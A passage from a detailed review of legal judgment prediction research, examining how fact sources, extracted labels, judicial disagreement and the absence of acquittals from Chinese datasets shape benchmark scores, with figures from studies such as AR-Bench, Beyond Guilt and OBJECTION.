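|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 40.2% |

GPT-4o's five-point gap is smaller than the drop in the human rights cases, but its scores were low to begin with. The courts fully supported 38.7% of the claims, so a program that always answered "fully supported" would have been right that often. GPT-4o beat that program by 17 points when given the court's facts and by 12 points when given the evidence, so it lost about 30% of its advantage without the court's facts.

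The experiment also shows how a court's account of the facts helps a program. Without it, the program has to work from the two sides' evidence, which has no natural order, and the models favoured the side whose evidence came last. In cases where both sides had submitted evidence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff 18.4% of the time when the defendant's evidence came last, but only 1.8% of the time when the plaintiff's did. Plaintiffs actually lost completely in 17.2% of these cases. The models predicted the facts before making these predictions, but that extra step did not remove the problem.

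The real gap could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues had no access to the original evidence and took their lists from the judgments, where courts had summarised each item. Their experts also excluded cases with very vague descriptions of the evidence. A program working from the original documents would have more detail, but also more irrelevant material and no court summary. The dataset contains no criminal cases, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models may handle conflicting evidence better.

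### Criminal cases predicted from indictments

The nearest criminal equivalent comes from Taiwan, where both indictments and judgments are public. An indictment is written before the trial, although it gives the prosecutor's side of the case. Sun, Chang and Chien (2023), in *New Horizons of Legal Judgement Predication via Multi-Task Learning and LoRA*, collected about 356,000 criminal cases and matched each indictment to the first-instance judgment. They accept that facts from the judgment might give more accurate predictions, but reject that approach because nobody could use it in practice.

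Their best macro-F1 for the type of penalty (imprisonment, a fine or neither) was 0.743. For prison terms, the best average log distance was 0.72, which with natural logarithms means the predicted term was typically about twice or half the recorded one. A single prediction that far off would have scored 0.4 out of 1 in the CAIL2018 competition.

Sun and colleagues took the penalties from the judgments but the charges from the indictments, and they note that the court may decide on a different charge from the one the prosecutor chose. The best macro-F1 for charges, 0.698, therefore shows how well the program recovered the prosecutor's choice, not how well it predicted the court's decision.

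*Prosecutorial Outcome Prediction with LoRA and QLoRA* (Chien, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 336,773 Taiwanese cases, gives examples of what an indictment leaves out. The model predicted guilt for a defendant accused of illegally possessing a weapon, but the court exempted the defendant from punishment because of mental illness, which the indictment did not mention. In another case, the model did not detect that the evidence was insufficient and predicted guilt, but the court acquitted the defendant. A court's description of the facts might well have mentioned both the illness and the insufficient evidence.

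When the models predicted why a defendant went unpunished, their micro-F1 was between 0.900 and 0.915, but their macro-F1 was below 0.39. About 90.5% of the defendants in the dataset were punished. If the task included them as a separate category, as it did in the 2023 study, a program that always answered "punished" would have had about the same micro-F1. The 2023 study reported a macro-F1 of 0.957 on this task, and the later presentation does not explain the difference.

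*Using Indictments to Assist Judges in Judging*, a Taiwanese thesis on theft cases, reports a best macro-F1 of 0.665 for outcomes predicted from indictments. None of these three studies also ran its program on the court's facts for the same cases, and no study of criminal trials seems to have made that comparison. The scores from Taiwan are lower than the best ones on CAIL2018, but the laws, charges and tests all differ. It is therefore unknown how much worse criminal-judgment programs perform without the court's account of the facts.

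### Forecasting from the record so far

Another way to avoid using the finished judgment as input is to follow a case as it develops and predict the next step. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, did this with 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city, containing 19,459 proceedings such as bond hearings, pleas and sentencings. For each proceeding, the model received the clerk's notes on everything up to that point, along with the charges, the defendant's earlier cases, age, race and gender, and the bond amounts. It predicted which of 20 outcomes the next proceeding would produce. Clerks write these notes as the case goes along, so most of the input predates the outcome.

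The model reached a micro-F1 of 0.57, against 0.18 for random guesses weighted by how common each outcome was. However, this score relied on the number of outcomes, which nobody would know in advance. If the next hearing produced three outcomes, the researchers counted the model's three most likely answers. When the model also had to predict the number of outcomes, it scored between 0.52 and 0.53.

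It did best on routine events, with an F1 of 0.99 for a first appearance hearing, which nearly every case has at the start, and 0.74 for the setting of a bond. Its F1 was lower for a guilty plea (0.37), a sentence with jail time (0.34) and a trial verdict (0.28). The verdict label records only that the court reached a verdict, not whether the defendant was guilty. The sample contains more cases with rare outcomes than an ordinary court list would, so the scores might differ in daily use.

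The test also gave the model some information that would not be available for a real forecast. Rosen and Culotta divided the cases into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the others. They do not describe ordering the parts by date, so the model may have learned from cases that came after the ones it was tested on. The court's database also stores a single bond total for each case, including any later changes, and the model received that total at every step after the first. Including those changes probably had a small effect, because the model relied far more on the clerks' notes than on bond amounts.

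A score of 0.57 here and one of 0.90 on CAIL2018 measure different abilities, because this task is to forecast an event and the CAIL2018 task is to classify a finished account. Rosen and Culotta offer their model as a tool for people who monitor courts, and rule out any use that would influence decisions on bail, charges, pleas or sentences. In one domestic abuse case, the model predicted with near certainty that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the court did not. The clerk explained in a note that the court had received no information about the victim. A wrong forecast like this can help an observer find a fault in the process.

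### A judge who has already found the facts

Defenders of the usual method can reply that a judge, unlike a lawyer before trial, may already have the court's findings. Once the judge has settled the facts and found the defendant guilty, those findings exist at least as notes or a draft. The judge could enter them into a program to see what sentences courts have given on similar facts.

Medvedeva and McBride criticise a system for human rights cases because its users must answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority. A lawyer would have to guess the answers, but a judge who had already decided those questions would have the input the system needs. They still oppose such use because they think judges should be independent and should not defer to machines.

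But the reply applies to only a small part of what the benchmarks test. A program cannot help with guilt, which the judge has already decided. It adds little on the charge, because the prosecutor has proposed one and the judge has just considered whether the facts support it. That leaves the sentence, which programs predict much less well than the charge.

Even for sentencing, researchers tested the programs on the published facts, not the judge's notes, and the court finalized those facts after choosing the sentence. A judge who has decided on a long term may describe the victim's injuries in more detail, and a program can learn to predict the sentence from that detail. No one knows how often this happens in criminal judgments. To find out, researchers would need findings that judges wrote and finalized before they considered the sentence.

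The fact section may also lack information that the judge has. Chen and colleagues' system proposes sentencing factors, such as a confession, repayment of the victim or earlier convictions, and has a language model rate whether the facts support them. The model is instructed to give a lower rating if the information is insufficient. If the fact section omits a confession, a judge could add it from the case file. That would probably improve the prediction, but the benchmark score would no longer describe the program's performance, because the test cases had no such additions.

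*Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* takes sentencing factors from the court's reasoning and the cited laws as well as from the facts. In its worked example, it infers a mitigating factor from an article of law that the court cited. A judge could supply the same information after deciding which articles on mitigation apply, but by then the judge has made part of the sentencing decision, and the program only has to predict the rest.

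## The labels: how outcomes are recorded and whether they are right

A benchmark counts a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the label, even when the label is wrong. The program that extracted the label may have recorded the judgment incorrectly, or the court may have made a legal error. Sentencing often has no single right answer, because the law allows a range of terms and two careful judges can choose different ones.

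### Copying the outcome out of the judgment

Most labels in the Chinese datasets come from regular expressions. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for testing programs that write whole judgments, gives the example of a man who took 81,000 yuan by pretending to arrange medical care. The court convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to one year and two months in prison. To label such a case, a program searches for the words "committed the crime of" and copies the charge that follows, then converts the prison term after "sentenced to" into 14 months.

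Zhong and colleagues call this extraction easy. It probably is when a case has one defendant, one charge and one prison term, but many outcomes are more complicated.

Suppose a court gives a defendant one year for fraud and eight months for theft, and orders him to serve a total of one year and five months. The judgment contains three terms, and a program that copies the first one will record 12 months instead of 17.

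If a court imposes two years in prison, suspended for three years, a careless search could record three years as the prison term. Even the correct figure of 24 months doesn't show that the defendant may never go to prison. CAIL2018 has no separate label for suspension, so someone with a suspended two-year sentence gets the same label as someone who serves two years.

A program that extracts prison terms in months may find no number for life imprisonment or the death penalty and record a zero, the same value as for a fine without prison.

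Some outcomes are also mixed. In the Indian ILDC dataset, a judgment that decides several petitions is labelled "accepted" if even one of them succeeded. A judgment that grants one petition out of five therefore has the same label as one that grants all five.

### How often extraction goes wrong

No audit of the CAIL2018 labels seems to exist. Xiao and colleagues do not report checking the extracted outcomes against the judgments, so the error rate in the field's most widely used dataset is unknown. The available figures on label errors come from other datasets.

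Su and colleagues found that their regular expressions fitted 98% of documents in a collection of millions, and that the other 2% had a non-standard or faulty format. The 98% includes any documents where a pattern matched but copied the wrong text. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused the *JuDGE* data for *AR-BENCH*, they found wrong charge labels, especially in cases with several charges. The extraction had sometimes mixed up the defendant's earlier offences with the ones before the court. These errors remained even though two law students had reviewed every judgment in the dataset. Li and colleagues corrected the labels but do not report how many were wrong.

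Language models can do the extraction instead. In *ChJGBench*, Hu and colleagues use one to extract charges, prison terms and other details from the judgments that the tested systems write. An extraction error can cause a correct prediction to be scored as wrong, just as a bad label can. They tested the model on 5,000 small extraction tasks made from 1,000 cases, and it got an average of 99.41% right over three runs. If scoring a case takes five such items and the errors are independent, about 3% of cases would contain at least one error. The average also covers civil and administrative cases, and Hu and colleagues give no separate rate for prison terms.

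Court clerks' notes are much less uniform than Chinese judgments. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (2026) describes US criminal records in which a finding of probable cause might be written out in full or abbreviated as "CFPRC" or "P.C." The researchers wrote regular expressions for 21 kinds of event, refined them repeatedly, and found no errors in a final sample of 100 entries, though that result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

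Court judgments sometimes contain errors that even perfect extraction would carry into the labels. *Investigating sentence severity with judicial open data* (2021) lists 39 problems in published Dutch judgments. Many are privacy slips, such as a defendant's name left in the text, but in one case the court cited Article 240bis instead of Article 420bis, so a program that copied the article number exactly would record the wrong offence.

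Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found similar slips in bail records from Harris County, Texas. They fitted many simple models to each magistrate's decisions and identified the decisions that none of the good models could predict, about 18% of the total. They read the hearing records for 100 of these. Every one had an explanation that was missing from the data: an error on the form, a charge in another county, or a detail that came up at the hearing. In one case, the data listed the defendant as released on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance. But the magistrate had written reasons against release, and someone had ticked more than one box on the form.

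A label error rate of 1% or 2% would hardly affect a charge-prediction system's overall accuracy, but it could sharply lower the scores for rare charges. Suppose a test set has 10,000 thefts and 10 cases of a rare charge, and the extraction wrongly records one theft in a thousand as the rare charge. Twenty cases then carry that label, and half of them are thefts. A program that named the true charge every time would score 99.9% on accuracy but only 50% on recall for the rare charge. Label errors could therefore explain some of the low macro scores on CAIL2018, though nobody can tell how much without an audit.

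### When the court was wrong

A label can match the judgment and still record a legal mistake. Courts correct some of these mistakes on appeal. In China, prosecutors can also review a final judgment and request a retrial if they think the court misapplied the law. Li and colleagues report that the number of appeals in China rose by 65.8% between 2015 and 2024.

When a higher court changes an outcome, it issues a new judgment and leaves the old one unchanged. Suppose a trial court sentences a defendant to three years for fraud, and the appeal court reduces the sentence to two because he had repaid the victim. A dataset that contains only the first judgment still has the three-year label. If it contains both, two nearly identical fact descriptions have different labels, and a program that gives the same answer to both must get one wrong. To prevent these problems, the makers of a dataset would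 have to link each judgment to any later decision in the same case. Xiao and colleagues do not describe such a step for CAIL2018 or report how many of its judgments a higher court later changed.

Linking the documents would not correct mistakes that nobody appealed. In a rare attempt to find such mistakes, Su and colleagues had two law students read each of 2,574 judgments for *JuDGE* and assess its format, reasoning, legal references, charge and sentence. They kept the 2,505 judgments (97.3%) that both students accepted. Cohen's kappa for the students' agreement was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

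This suggests that most of the judgments were at least defensible as written. But the students saw the court's decision before assessing it, which makes it easier to accept. They also had only the court's account of the facts, so a judgment that relied on a lying witness could still have looked correct to them.

### Testing whether AI can find the errors

Li and colleagues built AR-Bench to test whether language models can review finished judgments. It contains 8,700 annotated judgments in cases with one defendant. The errors in it are artificial. After a prosecutor had explained the common kinds of mistake, three graduate students altered real judgments to create six types of error:

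- a wrong charge that is easily confused with the right one
- a missing charge
- a prison term outside the legal range
- a prison term that ignores an aggravating or mitigating factor
- a fine outside a fixed legal range
- a fine outside a range that depends on the sum involved

Wrong charges were created by copying the reasoning and outcome of a similar case under a neighbouring charge into the judgment. In one example, a conviction for contract fraud became one for ordinary fraud, the prison term rose from three years and six months to three years and nine months, and the fine rose from 5,000 to 80,000 yuan. In another, a drunk taxi driver had attacked a police officer during a blood test, but the altered judgment convicted him only of dangerous driving and left out the charge of obstructing official duties.

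The models had three tasks. In detection, they had to identify whether a judgment contained an error. In classification, they had to identify whether the error concerned the charge, the prison term or the fine. In correction, they had to replace the wrong part. The table shows results for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Detection macro-F1 | Classification accuracy | Correction accuracy |
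|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 0.880 | 94.8% | 74.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3% | 0.868 | 93.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 0.811 | 89.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chat | 65.8% | 0.629 | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| LawLLM-7B | 26.3% | 0.250 | 39.9% | 31.3% |

The best models found most of the errors but failed to correct about a quarter of them. They were good at replacing a wrong charge but much worse at supplying a missing one. LawLLM-7B, a model trained specifically for law, did worst on all three tasks. Newer models may do better.

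The published accuracy, precision and recall figures for detection together imply that about four-fifths of the judgments belong to one class, so the baseline is a program that always gives the more common answer and is right about 80% of the time. The classification scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues left out answers that did not follow the required format, including many in which a model failed to name an error.

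They also compared people with Qwen3-Max on 150 cases. For correcting errors, people had a macro-F1 of 0.701 and the model 0.538. For detecting errors, people scored 0.495 and the model 0.485, most likely because all 150 judgments contained an error. With only one class present, macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5, so these scores would mean that people found about 98% of the errors and the model about 94%, not that both were guessing. If so, the sample cannot show how often either would wrongly flag a sound judgment.

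AR-Bench treats the judgments that courts issued as correct, so it does not measure how many real judgments are wrong, and a model that found a genuine mistake in one would lose a point. Its artificial errors may also be easier to find than real ones. For instance, to create a sentence that ignored a mitigating factor, the students raised the term to at least 90% of the legal maximum. The models also receive the court's version of the facts, so they cannot detect a false confession or a mistaken witness.

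### Judges who decide the same case

Even if a label contains no copying error or legal mistake, a different judge might have decided the case differently. The most direct test is to give several judges the same case. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) did this with 50 judges from the federal courts in and around New York. According to Horan's summary in *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments*, their sentences ranged from one to ten years for the same heroin dealer, from five to 18 years for the same bank robber, and from three years with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine for the same extortionist. Most judges will have been closer together than these extremes, but the study described a lack of consensus as the norm.

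Experiments that ask many judges to sentence the same defendants usually rely on short descriptions of invented cases. Simple Justice's *the sound of uniqueness* (2021), a post on a law blog, quotes an account of a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 defendants based on a few characteristics, such as age and criminal record. Judges may take less care with a short description than with a real person, or may fill in the missing details differently.

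The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes how a researcher named Uhl used a Polish examination for future judges as a natural experiment. In an exam lasting more than six hours, 232 candidates read the same court file of over 100 pages, sentenced the defendant and justified their decisions. Their careers depended on the result, so they had good reason to take it seriously. Some gave the defendant a small fine and others a long prison term. Experienced judges might agree more than these candidates, who were at the start of their careers.

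Data from real courts support the same conclusion, although the cases are never identical. TRAC, an organisation that compiles US federal court records, compared judges within each of 159 courthouses. The judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more in half of the courthouses and did not differ at all in seven. Some of the gaps may come from differences in the cases each judge happened to receive.

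Manchanda and colleagues paired similar bail cases in Harris County and found that both cases ended the same way 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. The researchers had first removed the decisions that their models could not explain, which probably makes each magistrate look more consistent. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases, so two decisions picked at random would match about 71% of the time. The paired cases presumably had a more even mix of outcomes, and the 55% should not be read as a rate for all bail hearings.

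Correcting the labels by adding or subtracting a few months for each judge's strictness would work only if a strict judge were strict in every case. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) reports a study of panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, where several judges decide the same real case. The study found that a judge who was stricter in general was often the more lenient one in a particular case.

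### Why the Indian experts agreed

Five legal experts, a law professor and his students, predicted the outcomes of 56 Indian Supreme Court cases from ILDC. Their individual accuracy ranged from 89% to 98% and averaged 94%, and any two of them agreed on 86% to 95% of the cases. The best program was right in 78% of cases on the full test set.

But these experts often had the court's own reasoning in front of them, because they read the whole proceeding except for the closing passages that stated the decision. Their mistakes came mainly from misreading legal language. In a 1962 judgment, for example, the court mentioned that it had accepted an earlier appeal, although it rejected the one it was deciding.

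Experts were much less accurate when they had less information. In *ClassActionPrediction* (2022), lawyers and final-year law students predicted the outcomes of 200 US class actions, which are civil cases, from the plaintiffs' complaints alone. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model. The 94% in India therefore measures how well lawyers can infer a decision from the reasons for it, not how often Indian judges would independently reach the same decision.

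### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement among judges limits how accurate any program can be. Suppose that for a certain kind of theft, half of all judges give 8 months and half give 10, both terms are lawful, and the fact description doesn't indicate which judge will decide. A program that predicts either term will be right only half the time, even with more training data or a better model.

In general, if P(y | x) is the share of judges who would choose outcome y in case x, the highest possible accuracy is:

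ceiling = average over all cases of the largest P(y | x)

If 60% of judges would give 12 months, 30% would give 10 and 10% would give 18, the best prediction is 12 months, and the highest expected accuracy for that case is 60%.

The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. With the 8-month and 10-month sentences, it is 50% for an exact match or for the usual ten intervals, which separate the two terms. It would be 100% if a single interval covered both. Under the *ChJGBench* formula, a program that always answered 10 months would average 0.90, scoring 1 on half of the cases and 0.8 on the other half.

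If a program does not know which judge will decide a case, its maximum accuracy on yes-or-no decisions can be estimated from how often judges agree. If a share p of judges would choose the more common answer, two judges picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 55%, as in the matched bail cases, gives a p of about 0.66, so the program could be right at most about 66% of the time. This is only an illustration for Harris County, because the matched cases were similar but not identical.

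A program can predict sentences more accurately if it is given the judge's name. If one judge always gives 8 months and another always gives 10, the name removes all the uncertainty. Zambrano found that models of individual judges outperformed a general one. Judges' names were deliberately removed from the text in ILDC, after legal experts said that a name can be a strong clue to the outcome and that keeping the names could have produced higher accuracy. That higher accuracy would have come partly from information about which judge the parties happened to get.

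Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy ceiling for CAIL2018, which would require several judges to decide the same cases independently. The ceiling is probably high for common charges, since programs match more than 90% of labels, though the court's own wording of the facts may help them. It could be far lower for prison terms, where an accuracy of 46% across ten intervals might be close to the best possible result or far from it. If a program scored well above the rate at which judges agree, the most likely explanation would be that the fact description revealed the sentence.

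### Past practice as a standard

A program's accuracy is measured by how often it agrees with past decisions, including mistaken and unfair ones. In Harris County, whether a defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables in the models for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This does not prove that the magistrates discriminated, because race may be linked to other facts missing from the data. But if some did, a program would be scored as more accurate for reproducing their discrimination.

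For sentencing, though, there is a good argument that past practice is the proper standard. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) explains that New Zealand law gives judges several aims, including deterring crime and preventing reoffending. Judges who weigh these aims differently can lawfully reach different sentences. Judges are also legally expected to be consistent with their own decisions and with those of other judges across the country, and the Court of Appeal has used this principle to review sentences. A judge who wants to treat like cases alike needs to know what other courts have done, and a program trained on thousands of judgments could supply that information.

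This argument supports following the general pattern of sentences, but a benchmark compares each prediction with a single judgment. If courts usually give 12 months for a certain kind of theft and one judge gave 24, a program that predicted 12 would be marked wrong, even though 12 is more consistent with usual practice. A better test would compare the prediction with the range of sentences in many similar cases.

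The argument also does not extend to guilt. A defendant can fairly ask for the same sentence as others who did the same thing, but their convictions are not evidence that he did it. A program that learns about guilt from past judgments also needs examples of acquittals, and CAIL2018 has none.

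## Predicting guilt when acquittals are missing from the data

CAIL2018 contains no acquittals, so a program trained on it can predict "theft" or "intentional injury" but never "not guilty". If the input describes a man who broke an attacker's arm in self-defence, the program will still predict whichever offence fits best. Acquittals are missing partly because Chinese courts acquit very few people, and partly because many suspects leave the criminal process before any court rules on them, so there is no judgment for researchers to collect.

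### How cases drop out before a dataset exists

A case can enter a dataset like CAIL2018 only if a court convicts the defendant and publishes its decision. Suppose the only evidence against a woman accused of shoplifting is a blurred video. The police may let her go without a charge, or the prosecutor may decide not to take the case to court. In countries that allow plea bargaining, she may plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence, and then no trial court examines the video. If there is a trial, the court may acquit her, and whatever it decides, it may not publish the judgment.

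This filtering changes the evidence in the dataset as well as the outcomes. Prosecutors have good reason to drop theft cases with blurred videos and pursue those with clear ones. A program trained only on convictions therefore has few examples of weak evidence, and none labelled "not guilty".

In China, as Lu and colleagues explain, prosecutors can drop a case because the evidence is insufficient, because the conduct is not a crime or the law excludes liability, or because the offence is too minor to need punishment. According to China Daily's *Youth crime declines amid intervention* (2026), prosecutors charged 55,814 juvenile suspects in 2025 and decided not to prosecute another 38,100, or 40.6% of the combined total. A dataset of criminal judgments would normally contain none of those 38,100, although many of them probably did what the police accused them of. Juveniles are also an unusual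 group, because prosecutors favour education over punishment for them.

Cases can also end without a verdict after the indictment. Dui Hua, a US human rights organisation that follows Chinese criminal justice, describes an unspoken rule that prosecutors withdraw an indictment, with the court's approval, when they expect to lose. Evaluation rules from 2005 gave them a motive by capping acquittals at 0.2% of cases. In 2015 a Communist Party committee removed conviction rates from the performance indicators, but experts in Caixin's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025) still blamed an evaluation system that rewards convictions.

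### How rarely Chinese courts acquit

According to figures Dui Hua compiled from the *China Law Yearbook*, an official annual, the share of defendants acquitted fell below 0.1% in 2010 and had not risen above that level by 2022.

| Year | Defendants | Acquitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 747,096 | 4,835 | 0.65% |
| 2005 | 844,717 | 2,162 | 0.26% |
| 2010 | 1,007,419 | 999 | 0.099% |
| 2013 | 1,158,609 | 825 | 0.07% |
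| 2022 | 1,431,585 | 631 | 0.044% |

These figures include private prosecutions, which victims bring themselves. According to Caixin's *Top Chinese Court Reveals 819 Defendants Were Found Not Guilty Nationwide* (2019), 302 of the 819 people acquitted in 2018 had been privately prosecuted. The acquittal rate for public prosecutions is therefore even lower. In 2024 it was 0.03%, or 418 people. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances* (2026) reports that acquittals and withdrawn prosecutions together fell by 13.6% in 2025 while prosecutions fell by 13.9%, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

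Chinese prosecutors tend to attribute the low acquittal rate to their filtering out of weak cases, which leaves nearly everyone who stands trial guilty. If that were entirely true, a program that always answered "guilty" would make few mistakes. But an article from a Chinese law firm, which Caixin summarised in 2025, describes judges who convict on insufficient evidence, give a lighter sentence and leave any acquittal to a higher court. A dataset would record such a case as an ordinary conviction. Courts have also overturned some convictions years later. In 2018 a court in Anhui province cleared five men convicted in 1999 of a murder, because the evidence was insufficient and the witness statements were dubious. Caixin's *Why China’s Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026) reports 116 people exonerated through retrials in 2021 and 39 in 2025. Neither the acquittal rate nor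 the number of exonerations shows how many innocent people courts convict.

CAIL2018 has no acquittals, probably because they were lost when a charge and a law article were extracted from every judgment. An acquittal has no charge of conviction to extract. Rarity alone does not explain their absence. Chinese courts acquitted roughly 0.07% to 0.09% of defendants between 2013 and 2017, so a random sample of 2.68 million cases, the size of CAIL2018, would contain about 2,000 acquittals, enough for a useful test.

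### Which judgments courts publish

The published judgments are themselves a selection. Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China’s Courts*, estimate that courts published about 68% of their criminal cases from 2013 to 2018, with much lower shares in regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet. Courts number their cases in order, which makes it possible to estimate a total from the published ones:

estimated total = m + m/k − 1

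Here m is the highest case number among the published judgments and k is the number of published judgments. If a court published 300 judgments and the highest case number was 450, the estimate is about 450 cases, two-thirds of them public. In a check against known totals, the median error for criminal cases was 4.1%.

The share of criminal judgments published online later fell sharply, from 75.87% for 2018 to 8.32% for 2022, according to a rough calculation in the South China Morning Post. Wu and Yang report a partial recovery since 2024.

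Courts have also taken down judgments that were once public. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) found in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* that the number of criminal judgments from 2013 to 2018 on the official website fell by 633,153, or 9%, between August 2020 and July 2021. Judgments for some offences vanished almost completely. They had earlier collected 22,828 judgments from 2016 for "picking quarrels and causing trouble", a broad public-order offence, but by July 2021 the website listed only two. For extortion, the number fell from 3,752 to one. That month, Dui Hua found that all judgments on crimes against state security were gone.

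CAIL2018 predates these removals, but a newer dataset built from the same website may have no cases at all for some offences, so researchers could not use it to test predictions for people accused of those offences. The counts are by offence, so they do not show whether courts withhold acquittals more often than convictions. The evidence on prosecutors is clearer. Lu and colleagues report that prosecutors publish decisions not to prosecute far less often than indictments.

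### Two ways to be wrong about guilt

Jeong and Lee report two error rates for a program that predicts guilt. The false guilty rate is the share of defendants labelled not guilty whom the program calls guilty, and the false not-guilty rate is the share of defendants labelled guilty whom it calls not guilty. Both rates depend on the labels, which can be wrong.

If a court tries 1,000 defendants and acquits one, a program that always predicts "guilty" is 99.9% accurate. Its false not-guilty rate is 0%, but its false guilty rate is 100% because it is wrong about the only person the court acquitted. A program that correctly predicted that acquittal but also predicted "not guilty" for two defendants the court convicted would be less accurate, at 99.8%, even though only this program distinguishes between defendants.

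The first program would score only about 0.50 on macro-F1, which would reveal the problem. But with only one acquittal in the test, a single answer changes the false guilty rate from 0% to 100%. A meaningful test therefore needs many more acquittals than an ordinary sample of Chinese judgments provides.

### Turning convictions into innocent cases

One solution is to write the missing acquittals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond Guilt*, using a method based on trichotomous reasoning, the three-step analysis of guilt in the criminal law of countries such as Germany, Japan and China. A court first asks whether the conduct meets the definition of an offence. It then asks whether something made the conduct lawful, such as self-defence. Finally, it asks whether the defendant was responsible, which a young child or a person with a severe mental illness may not be.

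The researchers took cases from CAIL2018 and two other Chinese collections and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant was innocent. In an illegal logging case, for example, the offence required at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so the model reduced the amount to 3. In other cases it added an attack by the victim or lowered the defendant's age. Five annotators with legal training checked random samples over five rounds and corrected the mistakes.

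The CAIL2018 test had 560 cases, 280 with guilty defendants and 280 rewritten to make the defendant innocent. When the defendant was guilty, a program also had to choose the right charge from 112. DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese model trained for legal work, got 61.07% of the guilty cases right and none of the innocent ones. The table compares it with Qwen2-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters.

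| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DISC-LawLLM | 30.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, asked for a verdict | 29.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, told to consider innocence | 35.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, asked the three questions in turn | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on 1,120 similar cases | 82.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on those cases with the three questions | 87.0% |

A program that always answered "not guilty" would score 50% on this test, so asking the three questions without training was barely better than that. Training helped much more. After training, removing the question about responsibility lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and also removing the one about lawfulness lowered it by another 8.6. Each of these two questions determines the verdict in a tenth of the test cases, so the program evidently got most of those cases wrong without it.

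The gains were smaller on cases from the other two collections. The best version of Qwen2-7B scored 68.0% on 500 cases from one and 56.3% on 80 cases from the other, where always answering "not guilty" would again score 50%.

Rewritten cases also make innocence easier to spot than in many real cases. The exonerating fact, such as a timber volume of 3 cubic metres or the victim attacking first, is already in the text, so the program has to recognise a legal exception but does not have to judge whether the account is true. But in many real acquittals, the court is not convinced that the defendant did what the prosecutor alleges. Some rewritten cases are also implausible. In one that Jeong and Lee describe, a man chokes his wife until she no longer reacts, supposedly to stop her from jumping off a building, and then locks the door and leaves.

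Some labels also conflict with Chinese criminal law. Zhang and colleagues count a defendant who is deaf, mute or blind as not responsible and therefore innocent. Under Article 19 of the Chinese Criminal Law, a deaf-mute or blind person who commits a crime may receive a lighter punishment or none, but is still guilty.

### Real acquittals and an added defence lawyer

Jeong and Lee tested the method on 3,412 real Korean first-instance judgments, of which 2,121 are acquittals and 1,291 are convictions. They found the acquittals by searching for phrases such as "lack of proof of crime" and "self-defence", and a police investigator checked the legal ground assigned to each. In 1,464 of the acquittals the court found that no offence was established, in 431 that the conduct was justified, and in 226 that the defendant was not responsible.

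In OBJECTION, their own system, one language model plays both judge and defence lawyer. At each of the three steps, the model gives a provisional answer as judge, then argues against it as defence lawyer, citing the facts of the case. It then decides again as judge, with instructions to accept only arguments that fit the facts. If the defence succeeds at any step, the system answers "not guilty" and stops.

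In one case, a man came to the defendant's home with a knife and stabbed him. The defendant pinned him down by the neck for about ten minutes while calling the police twice, and the attacker died. The model's first ruling was that the danger had ended once the knife was gone. Its output in the lawyer role cited the attacker's continued struggling and threats to kill, and the defendant's pleas for the police to hurry. The model's next ruling was self-defence.

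The table shows results on the Korean cases. All four systems use Qwen-2.5-7B, another model with seven billion parameters. Debate-Feedback is an earlier method in which several copies of a model discuss the case without fixed roles. The last column averages the share of acquitted defendants and the share of convicted defendants whom the system classified correctly; a coin toss would score 50%.

| System | False guilty rate | False not-guilty rate | Average share correct |
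|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' trained system | 82.9% | 50.1% | 33.5% |
| Three steps without a lawyer | 84.5% | 10.0% | 52.8% |
| Debate-Feedback | 43.0% | 5.3% | 75.9% |
| OBJECTION | 16.7% | 31.3% | 76.0% |

The system trained on rewritten cases did worse than chance, predicting guilt for 82.9% of acquitted defendants but only 49.9% of convicted ones. Jeong and Lee conclude that it had learned the artificial signs of innocence in its training cases. That is plausible, but the system was also trained on Chinese cases and tested on Korean ones, which may explain part of the failure.

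Adding the lawyer cut the false guilty rate from 84.5% to 16.7%. The rate was similar for all three grounds of acquittal, so the improvement was not limited to obvious cases of self-defence. But OBJECTION was no better overall than Debate-Feedback at separating acquitted from convicted defendants, since it produced more false acquittals along with fewer false convictions. This balance depends largely on the lawyer's instructions, and the false guilty rate rose to 58.8% with a milder lawyer.

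The result also varied between models. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding the lawyer raised the false guilty rate from 36.7% to 46.4% but lowered the false not-guilty rate by more. Two commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini (59.7% to 58.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (76.8% to 62.0%), improved less than Qwen did.

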